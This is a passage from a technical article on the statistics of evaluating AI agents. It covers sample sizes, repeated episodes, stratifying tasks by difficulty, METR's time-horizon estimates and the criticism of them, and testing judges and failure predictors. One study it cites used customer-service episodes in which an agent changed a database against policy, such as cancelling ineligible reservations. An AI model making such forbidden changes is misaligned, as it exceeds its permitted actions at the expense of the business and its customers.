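| Part due to the choice of tasks | 1.8 points | 0.22 points |
| Most that repetition can cut from the variance | 33% | 99% |

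At these values, the minimum detectable difference is 5.3 points after one pass, 2.4 after five and 1.3 after 20. It approaches 0.6 points as the number of passes grows. The figures for SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, are similar.

A new task is still worth more than a repeat at the same price, but the advantage is much smaller when comparing two models than when scoring one. Suppose an evaluator can afford 2,500 episodes per model. For one model's score, five passes over the 500 tasks give a standard error of 1.9 points, while 2,500 different tasks would give 1.0. For the difference between two models, the standard errors are 0.87 and 0.85. Repeats are then nearly as good as new tasks, and they are far cheaper because the tasks already exist. If each task cost $200 and each episode $2, the best number of episodes per task would be about 7 for a score and about 60 for a difference.

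These figures apply when the two agents are closely related, such as two checkpoints of one model or the same agent before and after a prompt change. Less similar agents have different strengths, so less of the between-task variation cancels. For pairs of finished models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the models' sampling. The choice of problems contributes a much larger share of the noise there than on SWE-bench, but repetition still helps a lot. The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, within-task noise was larger than between-task noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

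Wang also treats every task as independent in his coding results, though he notes that SWE-bench tasks come in groups and that correcting for this might widen the intervals. The tiny between-task component of 0.22 points is therefore best read as an estimate for more issues from the same 12 repositories.

High precision also has a drawback, because enough repeats can make any difference significant, however small. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, where one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other has a 61% chance. With enough repeats, the second model is significantly better, yet both models would get every question right if they answered each one many times and submitted their most common answer. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference has to be to matter.

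### Estimating ρ from a pilot

The formulas for several episodes per task use ρ, which an evaluator can estimate from a small pilot. Suppose the evaluator runs 40 tasks twice each. The agent solves 12 tasks both times, 12 once and 16 never, for a score of 45%.

1. Estimate the within-task variance with the formula used for Nguyen's agent. Each of the 12 tasks with one success contributes 0.5 and the others contribute zero, so the average over all 40 tasks is σ_w² = 0.15.
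2. Calculate the variance of the 40 task averages, which is 0.177.
3. Subtract σ_w²/k, the part of that variance that comes from luck. This leaves σ_b² = 0.177 − 0.075 = 0.102.
4. Divide σ_b² by the sum of both variances. The estimate of ρ is 0.102/0.252, or about 0.40.

A standard approximation for the uncertainty of this estimate is

SE(ρ) ≈ (1 − ρ) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) × √[2 / (k(k − 1)(n − 1))]

It assumes normally distributed scores, so it is only a guide for pass-or-fail results. In the example, it gives 0.13 and a 95% interval for ρ from about 0.14 to 0.67. For a 10-point margin with five episodes per task, the evaluator would need 50 tasks if ρ is 0.40, but 30 at the lower end of the interval and 71 at the upper end.

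Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for ρ. In the example, the formula above shows that reaching this would take nearly 800 tasks with two episodes each, and about 130 tasks even with unlimited episodes. Their paper's formula gives much smaller standard errors because the error falls roughly in proportion to the number of tasks instead of its square root. For GPT-4o on the 53 questions of GAIA's first level, with 64 attempts each, their formula gives less than 0.001, while the standard formula gives about 0.05.

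Measured uncertainties are closer to the standard formula. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which includes repeated runs of an agent, estimates ρ at 0.655, with a 95% interval from 0.389 to 0.846. Zhou and colleagues had 99 problems with five attempts each, and their interval for Gemini 3 Flash still ran from 0.44 to 0.71. They also simulated pilots by estimating ρ from two or three attempts on half of the problems and comparing the result with the other half. The estimates were off by about 0.10 on average. Using all five attempts reduced the error only to 0.08, so most of it came from having few problems. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they randomize whole villages or clinics. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, a study of five such trials, repeats a warning by the statisticians Allan Donner and Neil Klar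 against relying much on an estimate from fewer than about 40 groups, which in an agent evaluation are tasks.

Pilots for comparisons are even less reliable, because ω² is often small and the differences a pilot observes also include random variation in both agents' episodes. To estimate ω², the evaluator has to subtract σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k from the variance of the observed differences. When Wang left out this correction on MATH500, with five answers per question, the estimate was off by 70% even with 2,000 questions. Ning and colleagues applied a correction, but their results still changed with the number of attempts. With two search attempts at each of 48 questions, differences between questions seemed to account for 70% of the variance and differences between attempts for 17%. With five attempts at the same questions, the shares were 32% and 55%.

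An error in ρ matters little when choosing the number of episodes per task. If a task costs $200 and an episode costs $2, k* is about 7 for the estimate of ρ in *Science Prediction Universe*, 0.655. It is about 13 at the lower end of the interval for ρ and 4 at the upper end, but using 7 in either case widens the margin by less than 2%. The number of tasks is more sensitive to ρ, so a cautious evaluator calculates it with a value near the upper end of the interval. With one episode per task, ρ drops out of the formula for a single agent's margin, so calculating that margin doesn't require a pilot.

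An evaluator who drew the pilot tasks the same way as the other tasks can keep them in the main evaluation and re-estimate ρ as results come in. Researchers sometimes use interim estimates like this to adjust the size of medical trials. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, however, they don't yet know how far a trial has to run before the estimate is stable enough to use.

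## Balancing tasks across difficulty levels and task groups

An evaluator who knows that a test needs 120 tasks still has to decide how many should be easy and how many hard. Drawing all 120 at random leaves the mix to chance, and a draw with too few hard tasks makes the agent look better than it is. To prevent this, the evaluator can sort the task population into groups of similar difficulty, called *difficulty strata*, before the run and fix the number of tasks drawn from each. The same method works for other groups, such as repositories or types of customer request.

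### Defining difficulty before the run

Difficulty labels can come from the time a skilled person needs, expert ratings or other agents' results, but they shouldn't come from the results of the agent under test. Suppose the coin-flip agent, which has a 50% chance of solving each task, tries every task four times, and the evaluator labels a task "hard" if the agent solved it at most once. About 31% of tasks get the label, and the agent's score on them is 20%. If the evaluator runs those tasks again, the score rises to about 50%, because the agent had only been unlucky on them.

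This mistake is easy to make when comparing agents. A team might run its old agent once, give the tasks it failed to a new agent, and find that the new agent solves half of them. The new agent may be no better, because if both agents have a 50% chance of solving each task, the old one would also solve about half of them on a second try.

Using other agents' results to label difficulty avoids this problem if those agents are not closely related to the one under test. Two agents built on the same model tend to fail the same tasks, so difficulty labels based on one agent's results partly reflect the other's.

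The time a task takes people doesn't depend on the agent being evaluated, but it doesn't always match how difficult agents find the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, most of them in software. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Separate strata for 5-minute and 20-minute tasks would therefore improve precision little, although the human-time labels would still be legitimate.

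Human times are also imprecise. The 228 tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A METR staff member estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a researcher guesses the length instead, 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four, so a task labeled as eight hours could plausibly take two. With times this imprecise, a few broad strata work better than many narrow ones. Mislabeled tasks don't bias the overall score as long as the evaluator labels the population and the test the same way.

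### A minimum for each level

An evaluation that reports a score for hard tasks needs enough hard tasks to support that score, so the formula for the number of tasks applies to each stratum separately. With one episode per task and a success rate near 50%, a margin of ±20 points requires 25 tasks, ±15 points requires 43 and ±10 points requires 97. With several episodes per task, the formula needs the value of ρ within the stratum, which is usually lower than ρ for the whole test because tasks of similar difficulty differ less.

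The minimum has to be a number of distinct tasks. A rule such as "at least 30 hard episodes" would allow three hard tasks with ten episodes each. If ρ is 0.5, those 30 episodes give a margin of error of about ±42 points, compared with ±18 for 30 different tasks.

Even well-balanced benchmarks have wide margins of error within each difficulty level. ORAgentBench, which tests agents on operations research problems, has 32 easy, 41 medium and 34 hard tasks. The table shows the precision these task counts give with one episode per task and success rates near 50%. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb for the variance of a comparison.

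| Level | Tasks | 95% margin for one agent | Smallest detectable difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | ±17 points | 25 points |
| Medium | 41 | ±15 points | 22 points |
| Hard | 34 | ±17 points | 24 points |
| All | 107 | ±9 points | 14 points |

If an agent scored 60% on the medium tasks and 45% on the hard ones, we couldn't conclude that it does worse on hard tasks, because the margin of error on the difference is about 22 points. Repeating each hard task an unlimited number of times would narrow the margin on the hard-task score to about 12 points if ρ is 0.5.

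Balancing an evaluation across every combination of difficulty and subject can take many tasks. Three difficulty levels and four subjects make 12 combinations, so 25 tasks in each would take 300. If the evaluator only requires 25 tasks for each level and 25 for each subject, 100 tasks can be enough. The evaluator should still spread the hard tasks across subjects, because if most of them come from one subject, a low score on hard tasks may only mean that the agent is bad at that subject.

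### Three ways to divide 120 tasks

Suppose a company wants to test an agent on requests to its IT help desk. From past records, it knows that 60% of requests are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The agent's true success rates are 95%, 50% and 20%, so its average over all requests is 74%. The company can afford 120 tasks with one episode each, and it could divide them in three ways:

- *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum its share of the population.
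- *Equal allocation* gives each stratum the same number of tasks.
- *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives more tasks to strata that are large or have variable results.

Neyman's formula for the number of tasks in stratum g is

n_g = n × W_g S_g / Σ W_h S_h

where W_g is the stratum's share of the population and S_g is the standard deviation of task averages within it. The sum runs over all strata. With one episode per task, S_g is √(p_g(1 − p_g)), which gives 0.22 for the easy tasks, 0.50 for the medium ones and 0.40 for the hard ones. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.131, 0.150 and 0.040, so the 120 tasks divide into 49, 56 and 15.

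Equal and Neyman allocation change the mix of tasks, so a plain average of the results no longer estimates the success rate on real requests. The company has to weight each stratum's score by its share of the population:

overall score = Σ W_g × (score in stratum g)

variance of the overall score = Σ W_g² S_g² / n_g

| Design | Easy, medium, hard | Plain average | Margin of weighted score | Margin for hard tasks |
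|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 72, 36, 12 | 74% | ±6.2 points | ±23 points |
| Equal | 40, 40, 40 | 55% | ±6.3 points | ±12 points |
| Neyman | 49, 56, 15 | 65% | ±5.7 points | ±20 points |

A simple random draw of 120 requests would have a margin of ±7.8 points. The choice among the three designs changes the overall margin by only about half a point, so most of the improvement over a random draw comes from fixing the number of requests from each stratum, which removes the variance between strata (38% of the total here). Leaving out the weights when scoring the equal design, however, would lower its score by 19 points.

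Equal allocation does well here because no stratum dominates. If 90% of requests were easy, 9% medium and 1% hard, the margin of error would be ±6.2 points with equal allocation and ±4.6 with proportional allocation.

Neyman allocation has the smallest overall margin, but it requires the company to know the success rates in advance. Suppose the company takes them from an older agent that solved 80%, 30% and 5% of the three kinds. The formula then gives 72, 41 and 7 tasks. For the new agent, the overall margin is ±6.2 points, no better than with proportional allocation, and only seven of the tasks are hard. In a benchmark for many agents, each agent also has its own ideal allocation, but they all have to share one list of tasks.

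A safer plan is to start from proportional allocation and add tasks to any stratum that falls below the minimum. If the company moves 13 tasks from the easy stratum to the hard one, it has 59 easy, 36 medium and 25 hard tasks. The overall margin is then ±6.1 points, and the margin for hard tasks falls from ±23 to ±16.

In a comparison of two agents, S_g is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on each task. If both agents solve every easy task, S_g is zero for that stratum, and Neyman's formula assigns it no tasks. That is efficient only if the company can be sure that no update will ever break an easy task, so the minimum should stay in place.

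### METR's time horizon

METR's tasks form the best-known agent test organized by difficulty. They are used to estimate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. The current suite, version 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. It includes 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five research engineering problems. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second up to 30 hours.

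METR calculates a time horizon in five steps.

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
2. The agent attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the number as six, while a staff note from March 2026 gives it as typically eight.
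3. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. In fitting the curve, METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks thus gets four times the weight of a single task, a compromise between counting tasks and counting families.
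5. For the confidence interval, a computer draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each of those families, then attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. The middle 95% of the results from many repetitions form the interval.

The procedure in step 5 treats families, tasks and attempts as sources of random variation, so the interval shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks.

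The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* lists a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which give a β of about 0.58. With that β, the curve falls slowly, from a predicted success rate of about 96% on a one-minute task to about 43% on an eight-hour task.

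### Why easy tasks add little about a strong agent

The information that one attempt gives about the time horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on that task. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so an evaluator would need about 25 attempts on tasks with a 99% chance of success to learn as much as from one attempt on a task with a 50% chance. At 99.9% it would take about 250, because the result of each attempt is almost certain in advance.

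The same holds for comparisons of average scores. If one agent solves 99% of easy tasks and another solves all of them, their scores on those tasks differ by only one percentage point.

Dropping METR's 66 very short tasks changes the time horizons of recent models by less than 10%, according to the METR staff note. For older models, the error bars are "super wide" without those tasks, because a model such as GPT-2 could do little else, according to a note on METR's website by one of the original study's main authors. A suite that covers models from 2019 to 2026 needs a wide range of difficulty, but each model's estimate depends mostly on the tasks near its own time horizon.

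Successes on easy tasks add little information, but failures on them can distort the curve. The staff note describes a test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the analyst changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make a shallower curve fit better, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. With those failures changed to successes, a steeper curve fits.

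One remedy is to use the same slope for all models. The analyst tested about 11 alternative fits by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the model's results on it, and the one with a shared slope predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than accuracy.

### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

As models improved, tasks near their horizons became scarce. In the first version of METR's suite, 14 of the 170 tasks took eight hours or more. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total by only a third but more than doubled the number of long tasks, to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

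The new suite was too easy to give a precise estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to limit the estimate from above. Lee also quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

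An actual change to the task list had a similar effect. Descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Without those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, it changes by 5% to 10%. The staff note traces the drop to a handful of tasks:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
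| Speeding up a code-writing model in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Finding a scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |

The first four belong to RE-Bench, a public set of five research engineering problems, so the model may have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. The model also does well on other optimization problems, so the analyst thinks the scores are genuine. If so, the 40% drop shows how much the estimate depends on whether the task list happens to include a few problems that suit the model.

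More attempts at each task wouldn't have solved this. According to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range close to its time horizon. It never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task in that last group, ρ would be about 0.67. At that value, eight attempts at each of the 31 long tasks give about as much information as 44 independent attempts, and unlimited attempts would give as much as 46 or 47.

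By May 2026 METR had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The dispute over METR's graph

METR's graph of time horizons against model release dates has become one of the most cited pieces of evidence for rapid AI progress. Critics have disputed both its precision and its meaning.

The whole suite had 170 tasks at the time, but only 14 were eight hours or longer, so the estimate at the top of the graph rested on few tasks. The Decoder mistakenly wrote that the whole test "only covers 14 samples".

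In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks and to the human completion times, which he says came from an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. He also points to limitations that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He thinks the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human workers.

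The human times are less reliable for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed attempt is evidence that a task takes longer than the successful attempts alone would indicate.

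METR's staff agree with much of the criticism of precision. One of them, in a note on the method's limits, writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that readers should take the published interval literally. Differences between models are somewhat more certain, but he sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead. He says the suite was so small because writing and timing tasks is very expensive and the team preferred quality to quantity.

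His main defense is that the long-run trend matters more than any single horizon. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times should barely change the estimated rate of growth. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The choice of tasks matters more. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the first suite and 131 days with version 1.1. METR attributes part of the difference to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both figures show very fast growth, and their intervals overlap, but the estimates from two versions of the same suite differ by about 20%.

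The staff note from March 2026 reaches a similar conclusion about the statistical method. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower them by about 30%, though the analyst can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. The results nearly always stay inside the published intervals. The analyst considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the intervals already account for it.

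METR concedes more of the criticism about realism than it rebuts. It acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that agents did worse on the messier ones. According to the note on limits, most developers, including METR, write tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two, which can bias the selection. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't answer Witkin's objection, which is about what population the tasks represent.

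More long tasks would improve precision, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. A stratum of 25 such tasks, each timed once, would cost at least $200,000, and few experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs. Horizons for very reliable performance need even more tasks. The note on limits gives an estimate of about 300 highly diverse tasks in each time range for a 99% horizon. If an agent solved all 300, the evaluator could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 1%. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, because otherwise no agent could reach 99%.

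METR changed its approach in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of publicly available models. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially on tasks that a program can check.

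The update responds to both kinds of criticism. The longer tasks are hard enough for strong models to fail, which is necessary for setting an upper limit on their horizons, and the open-ended tasks make the suite more like real work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work is needed. The task of designing evaluations can't yet help rank the models because they all fail it, and a task they all solved would be no more useful for ranking. The design task can become informative as soon as one model produces a useful design.

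### How much of a benchmark preserves its verdict

Strata also matter when an evaluator can run only part of an existing benchmark. In the replay study, Huang used finished results from public leaderboards to ask how many of the tasks would have been enough to reach the same verdict about two agents.

Agent A beats agent B if its lead is larger than a chosen threshold, such as 0 or 5 points. At 0 points, solving one more task is enough. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the tasks in hundreds of different orders, stopping each time after a fixed share of the tasks. Huang then declared a verdict only if at most 5% of resamples of the revealed tasks contradicted it, and otherwise left the comparison unresolved.

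The rule also required the revealed tasks to cover every group in the benchmark. The groups were repositories for SWE-bench, combinations of difficulty level and data split for AppWorld, and domains for the τ-bench series. If an evaluator runs m of a benchmark's N tasks, and group g has n_g tasks in the full benchmark, the minimum for that group is

r_g = max(1, min(n_g, ⌊m × n_g/N⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula allocates tasks proportionally, with at least one per group. For a sample of 125 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it requires 57 tasks from Django, 18 from SymPy and the only Flask task.

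Huang counted a share of tasks as sufficient if it met the earlier limits (at most 5% wrong verdicts in either direction and 25% unresolved comparisons) and at most 5% of partial runs reached a verdict before covering all groups.

The table shows the smallest sufficient share, in steps of 5%.

| Benchmark | Agents | Threshold 0 | Threshold 5 points | Threshold 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
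| τ-bench series | 4 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | None up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

The main obstacle on both versions of SWE-bench was unresolved comparisons, not wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule met the targets for errors and coverage on both versions, but it left 56% of comparisons unresolved on Lite and 94% on Verified. On Lite, 27% were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks. With a threshold of 0, a single task can decide the verdict between two close agents, and that task may be among the last few. Raising the threshold to 10 points reduced the share of tasks required on Lite to 35%.

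The number of tasks required also depends on the coverage rule. When Huang lowered each group's minimum by one task, but never below one, 75% of Lite was enough at a threshold of 0. Neyman allocation, which used each repository's size and the standard deviation of the difference between the two agents within it, also lowered the requirement to 75%. However, Huang calculated those standard deviations from the finished results, and in practice an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot or from older agents.

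Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On the τ-bench series, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never covered the three domains in the required proportions. With this ordering and a forced verdict at the end, the evaluation missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points, including both cases with a lead of more than 10.

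All of these results are about predicting scores on the full benchmark, not success on new tasks. In AppWorld, 15% of the tasks (88 of 585) were usually enough to predict which of two agents would score higher on the full set. By Wang's rule, 88 unrelated tasks with one episode each can reliably detect a difference on new tasks only if it is about 15 points or larger.

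## Balancing tasks across outcome classes

Some evaluations, such as tests of automatic judges of agent episodes, need both successes and failures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave several judges 120 customer service episodes that two annotators had also labeled. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by canceling a reservation that didn't qualify. With the policy document in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct. GPT-4.1 mini, with the same document, passed all 55 correct episodes but also all 11 with forbidden changes. Each judge would have had a perfect score on a test that included only the kind of episode it judged correctly.

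An *outcome class* is a category of result, such as success, failure or policy violation. Studies that predict agent failures need examples from at least two classes, and studies that estimate how often agents break rules need enough violations. In both, the strength of the evidence depends on how many distinct tasks the examples in each class come from.

### Five hundred failures from six tasks

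Suppose an evaluator tests a judge on 500 failed episodes, and the judge catches 80% of them. If the failures were independent, the margin of error would be ±3.5 points. But they come from six tasks, with about 83 failures each. An agent often fails a task the same way every time, so a judge that overlooks the mistake once will probably overlook it again.

The design effect applies here too, using the correlation between the judge's verdicts on two failures of the same task. If that correlation is 0.5, the 500 failures carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the margin is about ±23 points. With only six tasks, the real margin is even wider. Sixty failures from 60 different tasks would give a margin of ±10 points and require labeling only about an eighth as many episodes.

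### How a predictor can score well by recognizing the task

A failure predictor estimates the risk that an agent's current episode will fail, so that an episode that is likely to fail can be stopped early. Researchers usually score such predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

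*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two Django issues that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one issue nine times and the other once. The predictor in the example uses no information from the attempts themselves. It assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy issue and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though it can't separate failed attempts from successful ones within either issue.

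As the number of tasks grows, pairs of attempts from the same task become a tiny share of the pairs used to calculate AUROC. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, same-task pairs made up 0.07% of the total. If a predictor went from guessing to ranking attempts perfectly within each task, and nothing else changed, its overall AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

The table shows results for 80,036 coding episodes by three Llama models. The "within task" column compares only attempts by the same model at the same task.

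| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, within task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the episode | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns, if the episode lasts that long | 0.746 | 0.653 |

A predictor that identifies hard tasks can help a team decide where to use its computing budget, but stopping an episode early requires knowing that the particular attempt is going wrong. In simulations with a fixed budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping was worthwhile only once the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early predictors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

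### Splitting by task and comparing within tasks

The most basic precaution is to split the data by task, so that all episodes of a task are either in the training set or in the test set. If the evaluator splits by episode instead, a predictor can learn that agents usually fail a certain task and use that on the test set. In a collection of episodes by 17 models, predicting from the results of a model's other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.894, while a predictor that read the whole episode reached only 0.726. If the claim is about new repositories, the split should be by repository.

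Splitting by task prevents memorization, but a predictor's output can still depend on how hard a new task looks. In the same collection, a predictor using only the difficulty level and subject area that the benchmark's designers had assigned to each task reached an AUROC of 0.826. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a predictor that reached 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks without data from any attempt at them.

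Comparing one agent's successes and failures on the same task removes this advantage, because the task's difficulty is the same for both, but the agent must attempt the task several times. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) instead compares solved and failed coding episodes in two other ways. It compares one agent's episodes across tasks, which mixes in task difficulty, and different agents' episodes on one task, which mixes in the agents' abilities. The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding episodes in which failed attempts were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but often shorter when the comparison was between agents on the same task.

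For a within-task comparison, the sample size is the number of *mixed-outcome tasks*, those on which the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If every success-failure pair has equal weight, a task with five successes and five failures contributes 25 pairs, but a task with nine successes and one failure contributes only 9. A few tasks can dominate the result if they also have many more attempts than the others. Giving each task equal weight avoids this, but tasks with few pairs then add more noise.

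### A balance sheet that counts tasks

An evaluator can check the balance of a data set by counting the episodes and distinct tasks in each difficulty stratum and outcome class. Both outcomes should appear in every stratum. If most failures come from hard tasks and most successes from easy ones, a judge can do well by predicting failure on hard tasks.

Suppose an evaluator has 12 easy, 12 medium and 12 hard tasks, and runs each task 50 times to collect episodes for testing a judge. The agent always solves 10 of the easy tasks, never solves one because the task is faulty, and solves the last in 30 of 50 episodes. The medium and hard tasks also include some it always solves, some it never solves and a few with mixed outcomes. The last column gives the effective number of tasks, calculated with the formula used earlier for repositories of unequal size.

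| Stratum | Outcome | Episodes | Distinct tasks | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Success | 530 | 11 | 10.8 |
| Easy | Failure | 70 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Medium | Success | 325 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Medium | Failure | 275 | 7 | 6.1 |
| Hard | Success | 90 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Hard | Failure | 510 | 11 | 10.5 |

Every row of the data set meets a minimum of 50 episodes, but four of the six rows have fewer than ten distinct tasks. Even ten is a modest minimum, since ten independent cases give a margin of error of about ±31 percentage points when the judge is right half the time. The 70 failures on easy tasks come from only two tasks, one of them faulty, so they show almost nothing about how the judge handles such failures in general. The data are even less adequate for a within-task comparison, because only six of the 36 tasks have both successes and failures.

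The 1,800 episodes could have covered 360 tasks with five attempts each. With the same mix of tasks, failures on easy tasks would come from about 19 tasks instead of two, and successes on hard tasks from about 24 instead of three.

### Planning for outcomes that nobody can assign

An evaluator can choose to include hard tasks, but the number of failures depends on the agent, so the evaluator has to plan with probabilities. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *q*, the chance of at least one failure in *r* episodes is 1 − *q*^*r*. With a 90% success rate and ten episodes, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

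The chance of seeing both outcomes is slightly lower, because all the episodes could also fail:

chance of a mixed result = 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

| True success rate | 3 episodes | 10 episodes | 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 48% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

The share of mixed-outcome tasks in a data set depends partly on how many times the evaluator ran each task. Comparing this share between two data sets requires similar numbers of attempts per task.

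To plan a data set, the evaluator first estimates how success rates vary across tasks, using a pilot or results from a similar agent. The evaluator then adds up each planned task's chance of at least one failure to get the expected number of tasks that will supply failures. If that number is too low, the evaluator can add tasks or episodes, though new tasks usually help more. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and the budget is 100 episodes. Running 100 tasks once each gives failures from ten tasks on average, while running ten tasks ten times each gives failures from 6.5. If the agent instead never solves one task in ten and always solves the rest, running ten tasks ten times each gives failures from only one task on average.

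Another option is to keep drawing new tasks, one episode each, until 25 of them have failed. This guarantees the minimum, but the run always ends on a failure, so the plain failure rate is slightly too high. In 1945, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane corrected for this by subtracting one from both the number of failures and the number of tasks. If the 25th failure comes on the 200th task, the estimate is 24/199, or 12.1%, instead of 12.5%.

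Evaluators can also use failures from a weaker agent, but these may differ in kind from the tested agent's failures. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained predictors on episodes from one model and tested them on others. The average AUROC was about 0.80, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included episodes from the tested model.

### Screening tasks with a pilot

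Gill and colleagues wanted to know whether successful and failed attempts at the same task look different, so they needed many tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. They used three benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and three models. They ran each of τ²-bench's 278 tasks ten times with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and discarded the tasks it always solved or always failed. They ran each of the remaining 200 tasks 50 times with each model. They set aside a third of the benchmark's tasks for testing. A training task needed at least eight successes and eight failures, and a test task needed at least five of each.

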